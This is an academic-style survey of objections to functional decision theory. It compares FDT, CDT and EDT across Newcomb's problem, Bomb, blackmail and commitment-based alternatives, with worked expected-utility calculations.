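Predictors can also rely on mere correlations. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor bases its predictions on nationality. Suppose equal numbers of Scots and English people play, and 99% of each group follow the national habit. A predictor that fills box B for every Scot and nobody else is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. A predictor that models each player's decision function could be right at the same rates.

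An FDT agent takes one box if Demon models her decision function, but both if he goes by her nationality or looks only at her eye color. If she is Scottish and knows that Demon goes by nationality, she can expect $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one.

An EDT agent who knew all this would also take both boxes, since she can already infer from her nationality what is in box B. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) makes this point about a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. The predictor in the story asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Neal says she in effect faces transparent boxes.

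To restore the original problem, Neal supposes that she has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what other philosophy students think. Her own choice is now evidence about theirs, and so about the forecast, but only if she thinks she is typical of them. The predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still be unable to predict what former intelligence officers do.

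Suppose an agent in a similar position knows that Demon goes by nationality but not which nation favors which choice. She thinks she is typical, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. The three theories then advise her as follows:

| | Demon models her function | Demon goes by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) |
| CDT | Both | Both |
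| FDT | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) | Both ($501,000 against $500,000) |

MacAskill thinks this counts against FDT. Most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithm. Demon might rely on a player's past choices, or he might paint the transparent box her favorite color, knowing she will struggle to leave it behind. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. Neal's work supports MacAskill's premise about prediction, arguing that someone with enough money could build a Newcomb game today by sorting people into categories, whereas near-perfect prediction would require simulating their thoughts.

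Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, doubts that anyone should want to one-box against such weak methods. He distinguishes "functional" Newcomb problems, in which the forecast depends on the agent's function, from merely evidential ones. MacAskill answers that the attraction of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. That is true of people who are persuaded by the track record alone, and FDT loses their support. But its advice to two-box when the prediction is based on nationality seems right, because a Scot who leaves the $1,000 behind gains nothing by it when Demon has looked only at her passport.

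However, her nationality may not be entirely separate from her function. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots, including her, take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children. If her reasoning had led to one-boxing, theirs might have too, and Scots as a group would have behaved slightly differently. That would matter only if a 10% change were enough to alter Demon's opinion of Scots.

Defenders of CDT can also care how the prediction is made. Neal, who is one of them, recommends taking both boxes against a statistical predictor, but only one against a predictor who simulates the player's thoughts. He argues that the player might be the simulation, as some of FDT's defenders say of the agent in Bomb, and that her choice would then cause the predictor to fill the box. FDT gives the same advice without assuming that she might be a simulation.

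### Demons who use both methods

A real predictor would probably combine methods. Suppose Demon makes a share s of his forecasts with a model of the agent's function, which is right with probability r whatever the function outputs. He makes the rest by nationality, and that method has a probability c of forecasting that she will one-box. Her expected utilities are:

- One-boxing: [s × r + (1 − s) × c] × $1,000,000
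- Two-boxing: [s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × c] × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The nationality term, (1 − s) × c, is the same in both lines, so it cancels. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing when s(2r − 1) is greater than 0.001.

A Demon with accuracy r can be modelled as reading the agent perfectly with probability 2r − 1 and otherwise tossing a coin. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the same decomposition to program an imperfect predictor for a learning agent. The agent consistently found the best policy as the predictor's accuracy varied.

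If the model is 99% accurate, FDT gives this advice:

| Share of forecasts from the model | Advantage of one-boxing | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000 | Both |
| 0.05% | −$510 | Both |
| 0.1% | −$20 | Both |
| 0.2% | $960 | One box |
| 1% | $8,800 | One box |
| 100% | $979,000 | One box |

If nationality is also 99% accurate, Demon's overall accuracy is the same in every row. A less accurate model has to supply a larger share of the forecasts, more than 0.5% if it is 60% accurate and more than 5% if it is 51% accurate.

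These figures weaken MacAskill's complaint that FDT would usually recommend two-boxing. As with the predictor who might be going by eye color, FDT recommends one-boxing if the agent even slightly suspects that Demon has modelled her, and she could rarely rule that out if he had interviewed her. But this depends on the payoffs. If box A held $100,000, FDT would recommend one-boxing only if s(2r − 1) exceeded 0.1.

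### Where modelling begins

MacAskill also accuses FDT of implausible discontinuities. In the first of his two examples, a physical condition like the lesion makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to be in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose someone checks for the condition and puts the money in box B if she finds the condition. MacAskill assumes that a functional decision theorist would switch to one-boxing because a predictor is now involved, and he asks why it should matter so much that another person puts the money there.

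*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, which develops a more practical version of FDT, considers a predictor who checks for a gene that is 99.9% correlated with two-boxing, and recommends taking both boxes. Reading a genetic test doesn't involve modelling the agent's decision function.

MacAskill's second example is more difficult. It involves a long series of physical processes, each slightly more complicated than the one before. The first is like the lesion, and the last is a full-blown predictor. FDT recommends two-boxing for the first and one-boxing for the last, so somewhere in the series a tiny physical change must reverse its recommendation.

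Demski replies that any theory based on expected utility has reversals like this. When the Demon mixes methods, the reversal is as harmless as the one at the accuracy threshold, since increasing the model's share by a hundredth of a percentage point changes the difference in expected payoffs by only $98.

But the processes in MacAskill's series aren't mixtures. If each one either models the agent's function or doesn't, the advantage of one-boxing could jump from −$1,000 to $979,000 in a single step. The expected utilities themselves would then be discontinuous, which Demski's reply doesn't cover.

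One way to avoid the jump is to say that modelling comes in degrees. Another is to let the agent be unsure which processes model her function. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes weighting each supposed link by the probability that it is real, much as Levinstein and Soares propose weighting different graphs. The agent's probability could rise gradually along the series, and the expected utilities would rise with it. But she can be 30% confident that a process models her function only if there is a fact about whether it does.

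According to the post, the right choice would also switch more than once. It recommends taking both boxes against a predictor who relies on nationality, usually both against a shrewd human with good instincts, and one against a true simulator. An agent who could tell whether she was in the simulation should take one box if she was and both if she wasn't.

### Which algorithm is it?

MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. For 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the sign has its usual meaning, the machine adds the numbers and then negates the sum, which is a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" in that country, the machine is doing ordinary addition in another notation. Nothing about the machine itself determines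 which description is correct. MacAskill concludes that whether Demon ran the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and that FDT's advice therefore does too.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that FDT needs two processes only to be isomorphic, not the same. Two processes are isomorphic if consistently relabelling inputs and outputs turns one into the other. The calculators are isomorphic because reversing the sign on one display always gives the other. This seems enough to answer the example. If 6288 + 1048 had a different answer, both displays would be different on either interpretation. Similarly, if Demon's simulation printed "2" for one-boxing and he knew how to read it, he would fill the same boxes as before.

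Relabelling risks making isomorphism too easy. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even a rock implements the abstract machines that some philosophers identify with minds, because one can pair the rock's successive states with the machine's. In *On implementing a computation*, Chalmers (1994) also requires the causal structure of the physical system to mirror the formal structure of the computation. *Computation implementation cognition* explains Chalmers's reply to Putnam as follows. The system must move reliably from state to state, it must be such that it would have moved correctly from other states too, and its structure must match every transition the machine could make, whereas a rock matches only a single run.

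A reader of Bentham's Bulldog uses Chalmers's account to argue that the two calculators run one algorithm with different labels. Under that account, whether a system implements a given computation is an objective matter, but one system can implement several computations. For example, a machine that adds numbers also computes whether their sum is even.

MacAskill foresees this, arguing that on almost every account a physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy had the same structure as FDT's algorithm, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy, which could matter far more than $1,000. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* answers that nobody has found a correspondence between a brain and the economy that an agent could exploit, so she can ignore the possibility. This is sensible advice, but it changes the theory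 by making her decision depend on which correspondences she can find and use. The post accepts that agents who are better at finding them will decide differently.

Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not imply that the economy varies with her choice. He also thinks that people need facts about computation for other purposes, since whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on which computations it is carrying out. This gives us a reason to look for an account but doesn't tell us what that account is.

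### Models that are not copies

Demon's model will seldom be an exact copy of the agent's function. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing one person's algorithm would also change a brother's, or that of an almost exact copy. Suppose the agent's function outputs one-boxing, and Demon's somewhat different function forecasts this. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no answer to what Demon's function would have forecast if the agent's function had output two-boxing, and concludes that FDT gives no advice in Newcomb's problem unless the simulation is exact.

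Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that a cosmic ray might disturb one of their two calculators doesn't help here, because the disturbed machine is still built to compute the same sum. A closer comparison is a calculator that rounds numbers to the nearest thousand before adding them. For 6288 + 1048, it displays 7000. If the true sum were 9336 instead of 7336, would this calculator display 9000? Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either of two answers. One is that it would still display 7000, because it only adds 6000 and 1000. The other is that if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, 6000 + 1000 might well have a different sum too.

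Demon's record can't settle the matter either. The formula for the mixed case assumes that his model is right with probability r whatever the agent's function outputs. But if FDT outputs one-boxing in this game, every FDT agent who plays it one-boxes, so their games show only how often Demon is right about that output. Other people's games show how well he models other functions.

Suppose the agent reaches her decision in ten steps, and Demon's model reproduces nine of them. If her function had given the other output, one of the steps would have gone differently. If each step was equally likely to be the one that differed, there is a 90% chance that Demon's forecast would have changed too. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

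The assumption of equal chances is arbitrary, but it matters little in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is better as long as the chance of a different forecast is above 0.1%. It matters much more in Bomb. If burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million, taking Left is better only if that chance is above 99.999%, so an agent whose Demon had missed one step in ten should take Right.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a puzzle in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to her until the game, and he defects. If she defects too, they have run the same algorithm, so it seems she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they have run different algorithms, so it seems she should have defected. The puzzle depends on the assumption that her choice determines whether the algorithms are the same. But two players who run the same deterministic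 function on the same input can't choose differently, so if their choices differ, something about them must already have differed. This answer works for exact twins, but with a near-twin the agent still needs to know how closely his choice would have followed hers.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes testing whether two processes compute the same function. Someone could give both a wide range of inputs and look for one on which they diverge, or use randomized trials to check whether a predictor relies on something superficial like a gene. A partial match may be enough. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond identically to a low offer and have nothing else in common. Such tests could rule out a Demon who bases predictions on nationality, but they show what happens when people reason differently, not what would happen if the same function gave a different result.

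### If a false sum were true

No test could show that directly, because a function can't give an output that it doesn't give. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that nobody has a good model of how to suppose something impossible. Mathematicians do it in proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. But they accept everything that follows from the supposition, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, then had FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars.

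MacAskill adds that the laws of nature rely on mathematics. If he tries to imagine a world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines one without atoms or electrons, in which nothing has any value.

The FDT graph prevents this explosion of consequences because the agent changes one node, recomputes what lies downstream and derives nothing else. But whoever draws the graph has then decided which consequences count. Schwarz asks, for example, whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same if its output for one problem were different. If they changed, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. The published rule holds the other outputs fixed unless the graph contains an arrow to them.

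Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because people already reason well about mathematical claims that may be impossible. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Nobody had proved or refuted it when they wrote, but mathematicians could still discuss what would follow if it were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation was probably a contradiction. FDT agents also don't need a general theory. They only need to answer questions such as how Demon's forecast would change, and people seem to have some ability to do this.

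This reply is fair for an agent who is still deliberating and doesn't know what her function will output, but it works less well for one who is already certain that she will one-box. She is like someone asking what would follow if 7 were not prime, and mathematicians have no settled practice for answering that. Also, a mathematician exploring an unproved conjecture is usually asking what to believe if it turns out to be false. An FDT agent is asking what would change, which FDT's defenders insist is a different question.

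Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has the same problem, since a causal decision theorist imagines the agent's body doing one thing while her decision function outputs another. Schwarz denies this. When he asks what would happen if the agent took one box, he imagines that her decision function also outputs one-boxing, which is an ordinary possibility because she might have been a different kind of agent. Demski argues more generally that if the physical universe is a mathematical structure, then supposing that any event had gone differently is supposing a mathematical falsehood, so CDT needs a theory of impossible suppositions too. He doesn't expect causal decision theorists to agree readily.

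Schwarz wonders why FDT needs the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is a contingent claim about her. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which she imagines using a different decision function. They object that Demon has predicted her actual function, so she would also have to imagine everyone who predicts that function treating it as if it behaved differently, which is again impossible.

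Their objection applies to a twin in another room, but not to a Demon who examines the agent before making his forecast. If she had been a different kind of agent, the twin would still have been the same, so Schwarz's supposition gives her no reason to cooperate. The Demon would have found a different function, so she can recommend one-boxing to herself. Under the same supposition, the agent in Procreation can stay childless, since her father's choice doesn't depend on what kind of agent she is.

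### The dispute over Joyce's theorem

Impossible suppositions also affect the mathematical foundations of FDT. Decision theorists often defend expected utility with representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. In 1999, James Joyce proved a very general one that covers both EDT and CDT because it leaves open how an agent should form beliefs about what each option would bring. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it also covers FDT, since FDT differs from CDT only on that point.

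Schwarz doubts it, for two reasons. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something. An FDT agent who supposes that her function outputs two-boxing presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. If the function in fact outputs one-boxing, arithmetic entails that it does. She is then certain of arithmetic and also certain that one of its consequences is false, which no ordinary probability function allows.

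The theorem also assumes that when an agent supposes an option, she is certain that she takes it. This fails for FDT in blackmail cases. If FDT recommends refusing to pay, the blackmailer will probably never threaten her, so she will probably never refuse.

The second problem looks easier to repair. If the option is the policy "refuse if threatened", supposing that option makes it true, even if no threat ever comes. The first problem remains, because it is still impossible for the function to select a policy other than the one it selects. Schwarz objects to the claim that FDT can use Joyce's representation theorem, though he doesn't think FDT must have such a theorem.

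Demski answers the worry about coherence with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These probabilities have many of the good properties of ordinary ones, but they don't require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. He considers this a substantial reply, but concedes that logical induction has not yet produced the kind of supposition FDT needs, and that what it has produced is closer in spirit to EDT.

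### Conditioning on the function's output

That concession suggests a simpler theory. The agent could ask what she would expect if she learned her function's output, instead of supposing that the output were different. She would then maximize E[V | F = a], an ordinary conditional expectation, rather than E[V | do(F = a)]. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this evidential version of FDT in a footnote, but they don't adopt it because nobody has defined conditional probabilities for false logical statements.

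Bentham's Bulldog argues that using conditional probabilities would turn FDT into an updateless form of EDT. The theory would be updateless because its formula still doesn't condition on what the agent has observed, and it would be a form of EDT because conditional probabilities preserve every correlation, whatever its source. Suppose a gene is 99% correlated with two-boxing, and Demon looks only at the gene. If the agent learned that her function outputs one-boxing, she would conclude that she probably lacks the gene and that box B is probably full. She would therefore one-box, although FDT is supposed to recommend taking both boxes. For the same reason, she would refuse to smoke in the lesion problem.

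The blogger then considers counting only the correlations between her algorithm and other algorithms. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so she could smoke. But suppose an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Its behavior is correlated with the output of her function, so she would again refuse to smoke. FDT needs a measure of how one algorithm depends on another, not just of how their outputs correlate, and the blogger doesn't believe a suitable one exists.

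FDT might lose less by giving up that measure than its defenders fear. In the comparison by MacDermott and colleagues, updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in Newcomb's problem, transparent boxes and twins. It also recommends not paying in the termite case, because a policy of paying is no evidence about termites before the letter comes. The two theories differ on cases like the gene and the smoking lesion, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise philosophers to abandon the smoking lesion.

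Even in the gene case, the difference disappears if the agent knows how common the gene is among people who run exactly her decision function. She would then learn nothing more about her genes from the function's output, so she would take both boxes against a Demon who looks only at the gene. She would still take one box against a Demon who models her, because his forecast would still be correlated with the output. She would thus reach both of FDT's verdicts without supposing anything impossible. But few agents could have such statistics, and an agent without them would give up $1,000 because of a gene she can't change.

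## Separating the rational act from the best policy

Many critics of FDT accept that an agent does better if predictors can foresee that she will stand firm, but deny that this gives her a reason to burn to death once Demon has made a mistake. Some of the proposals that follow keep the advantages of standing firm without recommending that she take the bomb. Others accept that she should take it but explain why differently.

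### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill ends *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with an alternative he calls global expected utility theory. Decision theories usually evaluate acts, but this one also evaluates motives, characters, dispositions and sets of rules. In each category, the right option is the one that maximizes expected utility. Global CDT is the version that calculates expected utility causally.

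In a prisoner's dilemma, a follower of Global CDT can say both that defecting is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. A cooperator does better if, for example, other players can tell what she is like, or if she gets chances to cooperate only because she has cooperated before. MacAskill would treat blackmail and the hitchhiker the same way. He rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases because the irrational act and the rational disposition that leads to it are separate things.

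In Bomb, the right act under Global CDT is to take Right. The right disposition depends on when one evaluates it, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million, the expected costs are these:

| | Before Demon's forecast | After she reads the note |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to take Left on seeing a bomb | Far less than a cent | $10 million |
| Disposition to take Right on seeing a bomb | $100 | $100 |

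A disposition to take Left is worth having only while it can still influence Demon. Once the bomb is in the box, an agent can't remove it by changing her character, so if she never committed herself to Left, she has no reason to act as if she had.

Nobody can both have the best disposition and perform the rational act. An agent with the disposition that was best before the forecast will take Left, which is the wrong act. If she takes Right, she had the wrong disposition. She can't switch at the last moment, because Demon forecasts her final choice. This drawback seems tolerable, since it was already true that the person who does best with predictors would act badly in front of a real bomb.

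Demski replies that if we can evaluate anything, we can also evaluate what the agent's algorithm outputs when its input is the bomb and the note. The best output is "Left", as long as changing the output would also change Demon's simulation. MacAskill's own theory then includes FDT's verdict. But MacAskill can accept this and still hold that the agent in front of the bomb should follow the verdict on acts. Demski thinks the verdicts should agree, with the best procedure leading to the best policy and the best policy to the best act.

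A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* sides with MacAskill, arguing that CDT identifies the most rational action in a given situation, while FDT identifies the best algorithm across all situations. In the commenter's view, Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical only because people call both the action and the algorithm "rational". The commenter suggests calling the algorithm "useful" instead.

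### Changing what the agent wants

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes keeping CDT and giving the agent different desires instead. He concedes that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. But he thinks evolution could have favored cooperation and resistance to blackmail by shaping what people care about, and he recommends books by Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn on this idea.

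The new desires have to be strong. Suppose a prisoner minds each year of her partner's sentence k times as much as a year of her own. With the sentences from Schwarz's textbook, k must be above 0.6 for staying silent to be better for her whatever her partner does. In the blackmail case, where exposure would cost the victim $100,000 and the blackmailer wants $1, the victim must value refusing to give in at more than $99,999.

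If Demon mistakenly threatens an agent who is that proud, refusing gives her the outcome she prefers. She therefore satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs and needs no earlier commitment to justify refusing.

Bomb is harder to handle in this way. The agent would have to prefer burning to death to paying $100, and that preference would be ruinous in almost any other situation. An engineer could limit it to bombs that a predictor has planted because of a forecast, but then the agent's preferences would just match FDT's advice. Schwarz doesn't want to do this, because he is designing an agent for a world where people hardly ever meet such predictors.

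### Acts that inherit their rationality

Gauthier goes further than MacAskill, because he thinks a good disposition can make the acts it leads to rational. In *Morals by Agreement*, he counts a disposition as rational if someone who has it can expect at least as much utility from her choices as she would get with any other disposition. He argues that constrained maximization passes this test. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to do the same, and otherwise pursues her own utility.

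In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary maximizer may cooperate in the early rounds to keep her partner's goodwill, but she defects in the last one. A constrained maximizer cooperates even in the last round if she expects her partner to be a constrained maximizer too.

Parfit's dilemma for Gauthier is that the self-interest theory can't support Gauthier's theory by recommending it, whether the self-interest theory is true or false. One way out starts from Gauthier's description of constrained maximization as "a disposition for strategic choice which is parametrically chosen". A choice is parametric if the agent can treat her circumstances as fixed, and strategic if she is dealing with others who respond to what they expect of her. Ordinary maximization could then be the correct theory for choosing a disposition, and constrained maximization the correct theory for dealing with other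 people. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why the rationality of an earlier choice should make a later act rational.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, quotes a reader who had come to accept a view like Gauthier's. The reader used to ask which decision would be most beneficial at the time, and concluded that irrationality is sometimes beneficial. Later the reader decided that the right question was which decision theory would be most beneficial. This view depends on changing the question, and it doesn't answer the original one for someone deciding what to do about an empty box.

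The philosopher Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's theory in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his own theory or CDT. He proposes instead to look at what people actually use the idea of rationality for, and argues that his theory serves those purposes better.

Fisher evaluates dispositions from what he calls a critical point. A reader of Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) explains the idea with counterfactual mugging, in which Demon asks for $100 after a coin lands tails. To decide whether to pay, the agent imagines an ideally rational version of herself who knows only what she knew at the critical point. If the critical point was before the toss, this idealized agent would adopt a disposition to pay, because it is worth $4,950 on average. The real agent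 should therefore pay, even if she had never considered such a game before Demon asked.

This theory gives an agent who never made a commitment a reason to act as if she had, but that reason depends on where the critical point is. In Bomb, she should take Left if the critical point comes before Demon's forecast, and Right if it comes after she reads the note. It is even less clear where the critical point should be if Demon based his forecast on a snapshot of the universe taken before she was born, when she had no dispositions. Even if the universe was already disposed to produce someone like her, she could hardly have adopted that disposition.

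Schmied's reader allows different critical points for different decisions, and suggests that using a single point at the beginning of time would come close to Schmied's own theory. But without an independent reason for choosing the point, Fisher's theory can support either verdict on the bomb, and the dispute over which verdict is right becomes a dispute about when to evaluate the agent.

### Plans that nobody made

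Schwarz describes the strongest kind of commitment, which Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne called "binding" in 2004. An agent who binds herself to one-boxing turns her future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. Schwarz approves of doing this before Demon makes his forecast, but he says that when the time comes, she will be carrying out a plan blindly and won't be deciding anything.

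This removes the bomb puzzle for a bound agent. She burns because of an earlier, sensible decision, and she makes no later decision that could be criticized. But it doesn't help an agent who is free to take Right decide whether she should.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has proposed that people commit to one-boxing even if they don't know whether they will ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz responds with Newcomb's Revenge, a case in which this commitment would leave them much worse off. General commitments are therefore risky, because whether they help depends on what the world is like.

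Edward McClennen argues that a rational agent can be resolute, which means that she carries out a plan even if a different act has become better for her in the meantime and she is free to choose it. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, also points out that Gauthier's claim about cooperative dispositions is logically independent of his account of fair bargains, so one can accept the claim without the rest of Gauthier's moral theory.

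A resolute agent needs a plan, and MacAskill's agent may never have made one. *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Chrisoula Andreou's survey of the arguments for resoluteness, distinguishes arguments that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision from arguments that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating, even against one's present preferences. Someone who has never considered Bomb has no decision to reconsider, so arguments of the first kind don't apply to her. Arguments of the second kind might apply, but they again depend on the premise that an act is rational because the procedure behind it is good.

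### Predictors as players

The July 2026 post that compared Bomb to ransomware proposes a version of FDT meant for actual use. An agent who follows "pragmatic FDT" decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much utility she can expect from it.
2. She looks for processes in the world that are probably isomorphic to her own decision process, such as a simulation of her.
3. For each one, she finds the rule from observations to acts that would be best if the other process followed it too. She weights the result by her probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT describes.
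4. She adopts the best of these rules if it beats CDT's recommendation. If none does, she follows CDT.

The post doesn't define when two algorithms are really the same, and it doesn't rely on a general theory of counterpossibles. The agent can ignore any match between algorithms that she can't profit from. She also has to be able to follow the rule she picks. A hitchhiker would gain most by looking trustworthy and then keeping her money, but few people could do this. She might be able to make herself genuinely willing to pay by thinking about how grateful she will be.

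Pragmatic FDT would rarely lead an agent to take the bomb. As with ordinary FDT, any chance that the bomb is there regardless of what she would do counts against taking Left. If burning is again as bad as losing $10 million, she needs to be more than 99.999% sure that the match is real, and testing a predictor would seldom make her that confident. If she is that confident, the theory can still recommend Left.

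Even then, she has to calculate expected utility as it was before she read the note. If she takes the bomb's presence as given in step 3, no rule that includes taking Left can beat CDT. The four steps don't specify which standpoint to use, although the author's treatment of Bomb assumes the earlier one. So pragmatic FDT makes it easier to identify Demon's link to the agent, but she still needs a separate reason not to update on what she sees.

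The second half of the post is about where FDT's odd verdicts come from. It distinguishes "straight" predictors from "counterfactual" ones. A straight predictor, like Demon in the original Newcomb problem, forecasts what will actually happen and acts on the forecast without the agent seeing. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise.

In Bomb, Demon can leave an informative note only if he is a counterfactual predictor. The agent's choice may depend on what the note says, so a straight predictor would have to write the note before making his forecast and couldn't reveal the forecast in it.

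People make counterfactual forecasts in ordinary games too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. A proposer who expects a greedy offer to be rejected makes a fairer one, so the prospect of a rejection that never happens raises the responder's share. The post's author concludes that a counterfactual predictor is really another player, and that it shouldn't be surprising if a good strategy against such a player sometimes does badly.

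Others have made the same connection. In an exchange that MIRI published in 2017, Soares's anonymous correspondent suggested that FDT is best understood as a way of clarifying ambiguous games, after which game theorists would get the right answer by their usual methods. Nicolas Macé, commenting online, describes a perfect predictor as a "Stackelberg follower", a player who observes the move of the leader (here, the agent) and then makes the best response.

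This comparison explains why firmness is beneficial, but it assumes that the agent has already moved. A Stackelberg leader can't take her move back once the follower has responded. In Bomb, Demon has responded to a move he wrongly expected, but the agent hasn't touched either box and can still choose. Calling her the leader treats her as already committed, which a critic of FDT denies.

The post also objects to thought experiments in which one payoff dwarfs the other, as in Bomb and Schwarz's $1 blackmail, because huge stakes can scare people into playing safe. Fear may explain some of the horror at FDT's advice, but it doesn't explain the disagreement, since people can also ask why anyone should leave $1,000 beside an empty box when nobody is in danger.

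### The great commitment

Schmied proposes that we stop treating FDT as a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that it can be good to commit in advance to some acts, such as refusing blackmail. Schmied therefore invites the reader to make "the great commitment" now, which is a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Commitment theory studies what this covers, and so how people should commit their future selves to irrational acts. Decision theorists can still study which choices are rational.

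The recommendations are meant to match FDT's. In Schmied's version of Bomb, taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The agent sees a real bomb in Left, panics and reaches for Right. Then she asks what her past self would have committed to. A policy of taking Left carried only a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, while a policy of taking Right almost certainly meant hours of cleaning. She decides that she has been unlucky and that this doesn't entitle her to betray her past self, so she takes Left and burns to death.

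Schmied thinks this makes it conceivable that a real person would take Left, because loyalty to a past self is a recognizable motive. Schmied compares it to getting up early because you told yourself to the night before, even though you don't want to. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether this loyalty could survive a threat of death. One reader would give up a few hundred dollars or even more to honor a commitment, but would not burn to death. Another is sure that even someone who isn't facing the boxes would commit to staying alive.

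Schmied is also wrong to call the great commitment good by definition. It may have been good to commit before Demon made his forecast, but it doesn't follow that it is good to commit now to acting as though one had. Suppose Demon examined an agent last week, she makes the great commitment today, and tomorrow she finds both of his transparent boxes full. Leaving the $1,000 behind gains her nothing, because her commitment came too late to influence him. By the causal standard, she should have exempted every forecast already made from her commitment.

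Yudkowsky raised a version of this objection in reply to Schmied. A CDT agent who makes a grand commitment becomes what people on LessWrong call "Son-of-CDT", which resists only those predictors whom the commitment can still influence. It would do worse than FDT in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher studies an AI system's old source code. Schmied answers that nobody has been predicting people closely enough for the difference to matter. This is surely true for human beings, but a thought experiment can make Demon as good a predictor as it requires.

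The commitment is also deliberately vague. When a reader worried about locking in something foolish, Schmied replied that anyone who later finds a crazy implication can decide that they never meant it. An agent looking at a live bomb has a strong incentive to decide that. If she is free to do so, Demon can foresee it, and her commitment protects her only when she would not want to escape it. Another reader jokingly asked whether the commitment means always demanding $9 of the $10 in an ultimatum game. Having committed to that demand is good if the other player gives in, but not if the other player has made the same commitment.

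Schmied nevertheless prefers one commitment to MacAskill's separate evaluations of acts, rules and characters, partly because of a variant of counterfactual mugging in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Demon might ask for $100 if a certain distant digit of π is odd. Once the agent knows that the digit is odd, she knows that it could never have been even, so her present beliefs don't favor any disposition to pay. An agent who keeps to what she would have committed to before learning the digit still pays. But an evaluator who uses the agent's earlier beliefs can recommend the same disposition, so this argument is about which beliefs to use, as it was with Fisher's critical point.

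People who might be expected to welcome the proposal disagree about it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the post, thinks that CDT and FDT are both right about different questions, and that Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. Yudkowsky objects that FDT takes the agent's algorithm as fixed and compares its possible outputs, rather than comparing algorithms. Wei Dai, in the LessWrong discussion of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, doesn't want to give up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a theory on which people should always do what is rational.

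Schmied doesn't treat the view as final either. In a later sequence of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Schmied argues that theories like FDT make full sense only with certain metaphysical commitments, and defends those commitments as true. Commitment theory was supposed to let people accept FDT's recommendations without these commitments.

Two of Schmied's readers suggest hedging between theories instead. An agent assigns probability c to FDT and the rest to CDT, then weights her gains and losses under each theory by its probability. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing gains her $979,000 according to FDT and costs her $1,000 according to CDT, so she should take one box if c is above about 0.1%. In Bomb, taking Left gains her $100 according to FDT and costs her almost $10 million according to CDT, so she should take Right unless c is above 99.999%. Since hardly anyone is that sure of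 a decision theory, hedging gives most people the verdicts they want in both cases. However, it assumes that one can compare gains across theories that disagree about what counts as a gain, and a convinced functional decision theorist would still take Left in Bomb.

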